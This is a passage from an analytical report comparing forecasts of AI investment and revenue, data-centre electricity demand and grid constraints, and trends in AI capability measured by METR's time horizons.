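Much of the gap comes from how Gartner divides the revenue. It expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion by 2030, but at most 30% of this, about $1.3 trillion, will count towards the cost of the infrastructure. The rest goes to companies that sell models and applications and often own no data centres. These numbers fit a running total of $3.6 trillion only if the $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone.

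On that reading, if revenue grows at a steady rate from 2026, the forecast implies that it starts at about $300 billion and grows about 45% a year, reaching $1.3 trillion in 2030 and adding up to $3.6 trillion. To close the gap, revenue would have to add up to $8.5 trillion. From the same start, that would take growth of about 95% a year, with revenue reaching $4.3 trillion in 2030.

Gartner's test also requires owners to recover their whole investment by 2030, although chips installed in 2029 and 2030 will keep earning money after that. Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030. If every asset lost its value evenly over five years, about $4.3 trillion of that would be used up by the end of 2030. The shortfall is therefore much smaller than the headline suggests, but revenue of $3.6 trillion still would not cover the $4.3 trillion, and owners also have to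 pay for electricity, staff and interest.

Gartner says the earliest that owners could earn a 12% return is the end of 2032. That date is plausible, because their revenue would reach about $2.8 trillion that year if it kept growing at 45%.

Bain uses a simpler method. Bain assumes that capital spending will be about 25% of the industry's revenue, as it is at today's cloud companies, so investment of $1.5 trillion in 2031 requires revenue of $6 trillion. Dina describes where Bain thinks that revenue could come from.

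| Source of revenue | Annual revenue by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Existing consumer products | $200–400 billion |
| Existing products for companies | $1–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots with advertising | $100–200 billion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles and industrial automation | $400 billion |
| Robots, simulations and digital twins | $900 billion |

Even the high ends of the ranges total only $3.3 trillion. The other $2.7 trillion, or 45% of the requirement, would have to come from products that do not exist yet. Bain suggests AI-discovered drugs, mental health support, and new materials for batteries and chips.

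The 25% ratio largely determines this result. An industry that builds ahead of demand usually spends a larger share of its revenue on investment than a mature one. At 40%, the same investment would require $3.75 trillion in revenue, not far above the amount Bain can identify. BCG's estimate, $2.6 trillion a year by 2030, is lower still. These are all projections of what AI companies need, not forecasts of what customers will spend.

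Bain's estimate of the revenue needed to fund AI has also tripled in a year. Its *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the need at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and the shortfall at $800 billion, after counting the money that companies would save by using AI. A year later, Bain put the need at $6 trillion and the shortfall at about $4.2 trillion. The two shortfalls are not strictly comparable, but investment plans have clearly grown faster than expected sales.

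### Debt, depreciation and the dot-com comparison

Companies can invest ahead of revenue as long as they have cash or can borrow. JPMorgan expects hyperscalers to spend more than $1.1 trillion in 2027 while generating a little over $900 billion from their operations. They would have to find roughly $200 billion elsewhere, even if they paid nothing to shareholders.

The bank projects $4.1 trillion of AI-related debt, about three-quarters of the $5.5 trillion of investment it projects. At 6%, interest on that debt would be almost $250 billion a year. Borrowers owe regular payments even if revenue arrives late, so debt makes delays more dangerous.

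Depreciation spreads the cost of an investment over several years in a company's accounts. A company that buys a $50,000 chip and expects it to last five years records a cost of $10,000 a year. While spending grows quickly, companies have not yet recorded most of each year's investment as a cost, so profits look better than cash flow.

On Vanguard's figures, the hyperscalers' depreciation would be about $350 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2030 if everything they bought lasted five years. It would triple while annual spending rose by about half. Buildings last longer than five years, so the true figures are lower, but depreciation would still keep rising for years after spending levelled off. If a new generation of chips made the old ones unprofitable, owners would have to record the old chips' remaining cost at once. Gartner warns that over $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be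 at risk of such write-downs by the end of 2030.

The usual historical comparison is the dot-com boom, when telecoms companies built networks based on exaggerated estimates of how fast internet traffic was growing. S&P Global compares the two booms by dividing capital spending by depreciation. A ratio of 1 means companies are only replacing what wears out, and a high ratio means they are expanding quickly. The ratio is now higher than it was at the peak of the dot-com boom.

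Investment is also unusually concentrated. The five largest spenders accounted for 13% of capital spending by companies in the S&P 500 share index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect their share to reach 52% in 2028. If these five companies cut back together, few other buyers could replace their spending.

But companies began this boom with much more money. In 2021 the companies in the index held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capital spending, three times the level at the dot-com peak. S&P Global concludes that the build-out does not yet rely on the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. It sees the main risk as companies moving from cash to debt before returns justify the spending. JPMorgan already expects them to borrow on a large scale, so the comparison with the dot-com boom may become less reassuring each year.

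This risk is greater for neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, because they can't support AI investment for years with profits from other businesses, as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can. In *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, Gibson (2026) reports that Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to reach $174 billion in 2030, too little for most providers to recover their costs before newer chips replace the ones they own. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by then.

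Dell'Oro, by contrast, expects neoclouds and AI developers to increase their spending by nearly 60% a year, faster than any other group. Both forecasts could come true if larger companies buy the neoclouds and keep building. If nobody buys them, Dell'Oro's 2030 total will be hard to reach.

### The case that revenue will catch up

Demand is strong now. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses in October, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) finds high demand and very high spending at Amazon as well. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply, which suggests that companies could sell more if they had more chips. Microsoft's October cut is consistent with this, since the company blamed late deliveries rather than a lack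 of customers.

Cloud revenue somewhat overstates the evidence that AI can earn back the investment in it, because AI developers are among the largest buyers of computing and pay for part of it with investors' money. That part of the revenue will last only if the developers' own customers eventually pay enough to replace that funding.

Revenue would have to grow 95% a year until 2030 to close the gap in Gartner's own figures. Gartner's forecasts for 2027 are encouraging, with spending on AI agents and assistants expected to grow 123% and spending on generative AI models 82%. But Gartner expects growth in the market for rented AI computing to slow from 96% in 2026 to about 38% a year between 2027 and 2030.

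Supporters also expect uses that nobody can yet list. Lee and Greenbaum point out that cheaper computing has historically created new demand. Bain's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) argues that three-quarters of the opportunity and disruption from AI lies beyond productivity gains, in new products and shifts in competition. Companies with that much to lose or gain may spend heavily on AI even if it does not make their staff much more productive. But much of the $4.7 trillion would only move between companies, and AI suppliers would receive a fraction of it.

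Even under a very optimistic forecast, AI revenue could catch up with investment only if investment grows much more slowly by 2030 than it does now. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2030, which would require $4.8 trillion of revenue that year if investment is 25% of revenue, the ratio Bain uses. If their spending instead kept growing 87% a year, it would reach $9.5 trillion and require $38 trillion of revenue, almost a third of today's world economy.

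## Whether electricity, chips and local consent allow the growth

Companies with money to spend on AI still need chips, power and permission to build, and each can take years to obtain. Electricity is the best studied of these limits. The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises its 32 member governments on energy. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April, the IEA (2026) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's total. It projects that their use will grow 14% a year, nearly doubling to about 950 TWh in 2030. By comparison, the leading cloud companies had announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026 alone.

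### Counting servers and counting connection requests

The IEA builds its projection from the bottom up. It starts with the industry's own projections of server shipments, above all servers with accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The rest of the calculation comes down to

E = P × u × PUE × 8,760 hours

where E is annual electricity use, P the rated power of the installed servers, and u their utilisation, the average share of that power they draw. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. It covers cooling and other overheads, and runs from about 1.1 in the best large data centres to 1.7 in older ones.

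The IEA expects companies to be adding around 20 gigawatts (GW) of accelerated servers a year by 2030. If a data centre uses 1.2 times as much electricity as its computing equipment (a PUE of 1.2), one year's additions would require 147 TWh a year at 70% utilisation and 105 TWh at 50%. Public data on utilisation are poor, so forecasters who agree on shipments can still disagree widely about electricity use.

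Utilities have to plan for their own territory, and many start from developers' requests to connect to the grid. A developer that wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre might apply to four utilities and build wherever it gets power first. Adding up the four queues would count that project as 2,000 megawatts of demand. If each utility is equally likely to win the project, each should count 125 megawatts in its forecast.

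The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* calls this practice "queue shopping". Developers also withdraw when costs rise or financing fails, and some never use all the power they requested. When the utility AEP Ohio tightened its requirements for applicants in 2025, its queue shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW.

The Texas grid operator's queue for large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. If the queue shrank in the same proportion as AEP Ohio's, about 100 GW would remain, still too much to be a plausible forecast for the next few years. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed schemes in Britain's queue could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

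Jonathan Koomey has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s. In his guide for regulators, *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), he warns that duplicate requests may inflate the forecasts, and that nobody knows how much computing people will want or how efficiently companies will supply it. He adds that analysts have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades. But his figures also show why utilities are worried, with data centres' share of American electricity rising from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023.

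Utilities still have a reason to plan for high demand, because a shortage can do immediate harm. In August 2020 demand in California exceeded the level that officials had planned for, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, so a utility that waits for certainty will be too late. Utilities can plan for high demand with less risk if they require deposits and contracts that make developers pay for power they reserve but don't use. These terms discourage speculative requests and protect other customers if the demand never arrives.

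### The IEA's projections for 2030 and 2035

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) gives four cases for data centre electricity use in 2035. The highest, Lift-Off, is just over 1,700 TWh. That is about 45% above the Base Case, so the Base Case must be a little under 1,200 TWh.

| Case | Assumption | 2035 (TWh) | Growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, bottlenecks resolved | 1,700 | 13% |
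| Base | Central projection | Just under 1,200 | 9% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, better efficiency | 970 | 7% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, tight supply | 700 | 4% |

In *The IEA Weighs in*, a reviewer of the 2025 report who writes as currentclimatedp notes that the only significant change in 2026 was a lower Lift-Off case for the next few years.

In the Base Case, data centres' electricity consumption grows 14% a year until 2030 and between 4% and 5% a year afterwards. Data centres added about 70 TWh of demand in 2025 and would add an average of 93 TWh a year until 2030, but only about 50 TWh a year after that. If 14% growth continued, consumption would reach about 1,860 TWh in 2035, above even the Lift-Off case, and over 3,600 TWh in 2040, compared with about 1,500 TWh in 2040 at the slower rate.

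The IEA acknowledges that demand after 2030 could be higher than in its cases, because manufacturers are investing to relieve today's shortages and energy-intensive uses of AI are spreading quickly.

The Base Case also assumes that growth in AI computing capacity slows well before 2030. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to roughly triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30–40% a year. Together, these rates allow AI computing capacity to grow 11- to 16-fold in five years, or 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

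Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is growing 2.5× a year. At that rate it would grow 98-fold in five years. With the same gains in efficiency, AI-focused data centres would then use roughly 2,800 to 4,100 TWh in 2030, around a tenth of the electricity the world uses today. Either capacity growth slows sharply or the IEA's figure is several times too low. If the IEA is right, the training runs Epoch projects can't keep growing 4× a year until 2030 unless they take longer, because a single run would need more than all the world's AI computing capacity.

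### Why the IEA's central figure hardly moved

In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres worldwide would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. A year later it projected 950 TWh, even though investment and the number of planned projects had surged. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) attributes the small increase to shortages of energy equipment and technology.

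| Bottleneck | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| High-end memory chips | Shortage until at least late 2027 |

A data centre can be running in two or three years, but a gas turbine ordered today to power it would arrive around the end of 2031. Developers planning to open by 2030 therefore depend largely on equipment already ordered. Most of these shortages delay growth rather than limit it permanently, which is why the IEA is more confident about 2030 than about 2035.

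Electricity use grows more slowly than capital spending partly because it depends on every server in operation, not just those bought that year. In 2024 the four largest hyperscalers used 20% more electricity than the year before, while hyperscalers' capital spending rose 56%. Rising prices widen the gap because they increase spending without increasing power use. Memory prices, for example, rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

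These reasons probably explain only some of the gap. The IEA calculates that its projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. The largest cloud companies had already announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026 when the IEA published. Its projection is therefore consistent with investment hardly growing after 2026. Analysts expect the five largest American spenders alone to invest $5.3 trillion by 2030. Unless higher prices or spending unrelated to data centres account for much of that money, the analysts' forecast is too high or the IEA's projection is too low.

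The IEA's method also makes it slow to revise its projection. The main input is the industry's shipment forecast, in which the number of accelerators sold each year rises 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year. If manufacturers expand faster than they expect, the IEA's figure will rise only after theirs does. The IEA's figure has not changed so far, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported much the same outlook in November.

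### BloombergNEF's much larger revision

The research firm BloombergNEF tracks individual construction projects, and its forecasts have risen quickly. They cover only the United States and measure installed capacity in gigawatts, not electricity used over a year. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raises the forecast for 2030 by 52% and the one for 2035 by 83%. The earlier values in the table follow from those percentages and from Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*.

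| Date of forecast | US capacity in 2030 | US capacity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | About 78 GW |
| December 2025 | About 78 GW | 106 GW |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW |

American data centres had a capacity of just over 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to Utility Dive. BloombergNEF's new forecast implies growth of about 20% a year until 2030 and 10% a year from then until 2035. This is faster than the IEA expects in both periods, but BloombergNEF also expects the growth rate to fall by about half after 2030.

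Comparing the two forecasts requires an estimate of how much of their capacity data centres use. They consume 5.9% of American electricity today, about 250 TWh a year, which is roughly 60% of what 47 GW would use running at full power all year. At the same rate, 118 GW would use about 620 TWh in 2030. The IEA's 2025 report projected about 425 TWh for the United States. Replacing that figure with the 620 TWh implied by BloombergNEF's forecast would raise the world total for 2030 to about 1,150 TWh and the growth rate to 19% a year. The two forecasts differ substantially, but by much less than an 83% revision suggests.

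BloombergNEF's main reason for the increase is that developers announced another 101 GW of American projects between December and July. These announcements are weaker evidence for 2030 than for 2035, because hyperscalers take 5.3 years on average to plan and build a data centre, and other developers take 8.4. A project that began in mid-2026 would therefore open in late 2031 if a hyperscaler built it, or in late 2034 if another developer did. Some of the newly announced projects were probably under way already, and development times are getting shorter, but most of the new capacity is at an early stage. Companies that have never built a data centre are developing 52 of the 100 largest projects.

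Power may also run short. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centres in a year. Even if it connected that much every year until 2035, developers would still need 48 GW of on-site gas generation for data centres to reach 194 GW. They have announced 124 GW of on-site gas, but only 56% of it has a target date. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need to ensure a reliable supply. They would also have to compete with other buyers for scarce turbines.

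BloombergNEF's forecast is near the middle of published estimates for 2030, which differ by about 100 GW. S&P expects more than 180 GW. BloombergNEF's forecast may be too low, since actual capacity in 2025 was 16% above what the firm had forecast.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known overestimate came during the dot-com boom, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* in 1999 that half the electric grid could be powering the internet economy within a decade. Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues found that the forecast rested on an estimate of the internet's existing electricity use that was about eight times too high. Even in 2024, all computing, including personal computers and phones, used only about 6% of the world's electricity.

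A later projection from the same laboratory could have led readers to make the opposite mistake and underestimate growth. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than the 70 TWh it estimated for 2014. Demand for computing was growing fast, but companies were moving work from half-idle server rooms to large, efficient data centres. The projection was close, since data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2020, or about 80 TWh. Then the easy savings ran out and AI servers spread. In 2024 the laboratory estimated that data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023, more than twice what it had projected for 2020.

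Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projects that US data centres will use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity in 2028, growing 13% to 27% a year. BloombergNEF's capacity forecast implies about 430 TWh that year if utilisation stays at today's level, which is near the middle of Berkeley Lab's range.

Utilities have wrongly assumed before that demand would keep growing. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years, and around 1970 forecasters assumed it would continue to double every decade. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants to meet the expected demand, but the energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend. The utility finished only one of the plants and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and some customers still pay for the abandoned reactors.

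Huber and Mills started from a wrong figure, which better measurement could have fixed. The other two cases are more worrying for forecasts to 2030, because the past data were roughly right but the trend changed. Data-centre electricity consumption grew 17% in 2025, as the IEA had projected, but one accurate year is little evidence of how accurate its projections will be over the next five.

### Chips, memory and unmet demand

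Memory is the tightest limit on chips at the moment. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A leading chip system held less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will hold more than 1,000 by 2027. Manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later. A new factory takes about two years to start production.

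The IEA cites analysts who estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. This is close to what the IEA's Base Case needs and is the best argument against a much higher forecast for the next two years. After that, the limit should rise as new factories open. War in the Middle East is also a risk, because chipmakers need helium to cool their equipment and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict.

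BloombergNEF has also estimated that chip sales would justify adding 325 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States, if nothing else limited growth. Its main forecast for 2033 is 63 GW lower because of energy constraints. On this estimate, power becomes a tighter limit than chips in the United States by 2033, although companies could close part of the gap by building elsewhere, replacing old chips sooner or buying fewer new ones.

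Demand for tokens is outgrowing supply, and Epoch AI estimates that it is rising about 10× a year. Demand for electricity doesn't necessarily rise as fast, because the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people only wanted more of the same tasks, tenfold growth would need no extra power.

Ordinary chatbot questions use little electricity. The IEA calculates that 10 billion a day, about as many as all internet searches, would need less than 4 TWh a year even at a generous 1 watt-hour each, under 1% of what data centres use. The IEA's projection therefore depends on heavier uses, such as video generation and agents that work through long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. AI companies have not published how they expect to divide their planned capacity among these uses, so outsiders can't check whether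 demand will fill it.

### Local opposition

Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026 New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on data-centre development, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*. BloombergNEF counted 20 cancelled projects in the year to July 2026 and considered public opposition a factor but not yet a major one, because far more projects were going ahead.

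Inside Climate News reports that nearly every major project faces local opposition over land, power or water use. In Janesville, Wisconsin, city officials rejected a plan for a data centre on the site of a former General Motors factory in response to public concerns. Voters there and elsewhere in Wisconsin elected opponents of data centres in 2026.

A developer refused in one town can try another, so local refusals probably move more projects than they stop. Moving still takes time, especially for newer developers, which already spend an average of 5.7 years before construction starts. If opposition delayed the whole American build-out by one year, BloombergNEF's path would reach about 98 GW in 2030 instead of 118 GW. State policy could have a larger effect because it closes many sites at once. At least 37 states offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025, and at least nine have considered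 repealing them.

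## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

Money, chips and electricity limit how much computing AI developers can use, but projections of what AI will do in 2030 also assume that more computing will keep producing more capable models. Many rely on a single chart, METR's plot of models' time horizons against their release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the test behind the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By August 2026, however, the group considered time horizons a weak basis for forecasts.

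### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores every answer.

| Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
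| 9 minutes | Fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster |

METR first had professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock. They made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and for each model METR fitted a logistic curve relating success to task length:

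p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 10-hour horizon at 50% would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 36% of 20-hour tasks and 12% of 100-hour tasks. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on those of about three minutes or less.

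METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, an example that METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *47* (2026). This is how long the tasks would take a person. People often misread such figures as the time the AI takes, which may be much shorter.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the slope gave a doubling time of about seven months. The best of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the points onto a line.

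### From seven months to 3.6

Estimates of the doubling time have since fallen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks and published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers.

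| Estimate | Models or tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | Models of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Enlarged set of tasks | 3.6 months | 10× |

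Some of the fall came from METR changing its tasks, which cut its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. But the two January estimates use the same tasks and differ only in which models they include, and the one that starts later shows much faster growth. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days. The line on a logarithmic chart therefore bends upwards around 2024, so growth has been faster than a single exponential.

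It is less clear that growth kept speeding up in 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January. Comparing the horizons directly gives an even slower rate. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the January tasks, and the best public model had one of 27 hours a year later, which is 2.3 doublings, or about one every five months. But that comparison mixes two sets of tasks, and harder tasks may have lowered the estimates for every recent model, so the growth rate within one set is more reliable.

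The data are also thinnest for long tasks. The January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that when Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the model succeeded at almost every task in the set, which made it hard to tell very capable models apart.

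Harder tasks fix this for a while, but timing people on them takes many hours. If two people each attempted 50 new 32-hour tasks, they would work 3,200 hours in total, more than all the timed attempts in the original study took combined. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would pass 32 hours within about a month of METR's November update.

### Tasks that need judgement

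A program can check the answers to METR's main tasks, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train their models. Such training works poorly for tasks where success is vague or takes months to confirm, such as choosing a direction for scientific research.

In November METR therefore included tasks that people have to grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. They also found that models are improving at work that is hard to score.

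These results count against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since such a researcher would have to design good tests. But they are weak evidence about how fast capability is growing. If models produce no useful designs this year, nobody can calculate their rate of improvement, and they could start to succeed within a year or remain at zero for several.

METR's earlier evidence on messy work was more encouraging. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as whether a task was novel or the situation changed while the model was working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves. However, a program scored all of these tasks, so the results don't establish how fast models' judgement is improving.

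Epoch AI has a similar reservation about the acceleration it found in 2026. The three measures that sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Extending the trend to 2030

METR counts 167 working hours in a month, or about 2,000 in a year. The end of 2030 is just over 49 months after its November update. In that time, a starting figure of 27 hours would double seven times at the original rate and almost fourteen times at the latest one.

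| Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 1.8 working years |
| 131 days | 6.9× | 38 working years |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 180 working years |
| 89 days | 17× | 1,600 working years |

All four rates come from METR's own work, but the results differ by a factor of about 900. A model with a horizon of 1.8 years could do many projects that now occupy an engineer for months. No person can work on a task for 180 years, so a horizon that long could only mean a project that keeps, for example, 180 people busy for a year. METR could not time such a project, and the people in it would have to coordinate, a difficulty that the trend so far does not cover.

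Extending the trend to 2040 at the same rate makes even less sense. With a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would reach about 260,000 working years. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it would reach about 2 trillion working years, which is more than five centuries of work by everyone now employed in the world. Either growth slows sharply after 2030 or the time horizon stops being a useful measure.

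The choice of growth rate matters less for the nearer future. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, AI would reach a one-month horizon in about September 2027 at the most recent growth rate and in mid-2028 at the original rate. Both dates are earlier than the range of late 2028 to early 2031 that Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025.

A paper published in 2026 claims that AI will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. If capability means the time horizon, this figure is probably too low. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so 5,000 times that is 292 hours, or less than two months of work. Public models already have roughly 460 times GPT-4's horizon. They would reach 5,000 times in late 2027 at the latest growth rate, or in late 2028 at the original rate. By the end of 2030, the multiple would be about 60,000 at the original rate and 6 million at the latest.

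Other measures give very different numbers. If GPT-4 solves 40% of the problems in a test, no later model can score more than 2.5 times as high. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, so a 5,000-fold increase would be an unremarkable forecast of computing power.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure can support claims of this kind, because AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. A higher benchmark score is evidence that a model is better, but the gap in scores may not reflect how much better it is. On this view, "5,000 times as capable" has no definite meaning, and anyone making the claim should say which quantity will grow 5,000-fold.

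### The S-curve forecast and later models

The simplest S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 levels off at a time horizon of roughly three and a half hours. That is twice the 100 minutes or so that the best models had reached in June 2025, the curve's midpoint. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks of their paper, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the level where the curve flattens.

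The way they fitted the curve helps explain the error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. A 20% error on a model with a 170-minute horizon is 34 minutes, which adds 1,156 to the total when squared. The same percentage error on a four-minute horizon adds only 0.64. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, which all came out within about a year, and an exponential looks much like a straight line over such a short period.

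Ge and colleagues also offered a more interesting model with two components. One is the base ability a language model gets from its initial training, and the other is reasoning, which developers began to train intensively in 2024:

h = c·b·(1 + k·r)

Base ability b and reasoning r each follow an S-curve over time, and c and k are constants. Because b and r multiply, a new technique can keep total growth going while an older one levels off. If three techniques each contribute a continuous growth rate of 0.5 a year, the total rate is 1.5. The total falls to 1.0 when one technique levels off, and unless someone has found a fourth, growth stops when all three have levelled off.

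The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version tracked METR's exponential closely until about July 2026 and then levelled off, so later models are a fair test of it. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint. If METR's old trend passed through the last model in the data, which had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by July 2026. Even if both components then doubled, the horizon would stay below 26 hours.

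METR reported 27 hours in November, just above this generous limit and well above the roughly 13 hours that reasoning alone would allow. METR used different tasks, so the margin is too small to reject the model outright. The 3.6-month doubling time is better evidence against a plateau, because growth should already have been slowing at the midpoint of the reasoning curve.

Their explanation of past growth could still be right. They say that exponential progress can't continue without new breakthroughs, and that a curve fitted to past horizons can't be used to predict whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Anyone who extends METR's line to 2030 assumes that researchers, or AI systems, will keep making breakthroughs.

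### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept that horizons have grown exponentially and ask what a longer horizon means. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data using item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the same set of answers.

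Difficulty for AI rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted success on tasks not used in the fitting better than a version of METR's method did, on all twelve measures they tried. The two methods differ most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and nearly agree for the strongest models. This makes GPT-4 a particularly poor baseline for claims about how many times better AI has become.

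They also calculated an ability score for each AI that doesn't involve human time. When they converted the scores to minutes, assuming that each equal increase in ability multiplies the time by the same factor, the results nearly matched METR's horizons. So the upward trend doesn't depend on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But the ability scores themselves rise roughly linearly, even though the same progress is exponential when measured in hours.

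Someone who wants to hand an AI one particular kind of work will see an S-curve rather than either of these patterns. When the horizon grows exponentially, the success rate on any fixed task rises fastest in the middle. With the success curve described earlier, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 14% of eight-hour tasks. That rises to 50% after the horizon doubles three times, and to 86% after three more doublings. Three doublings take about 11 months at the latest rate.

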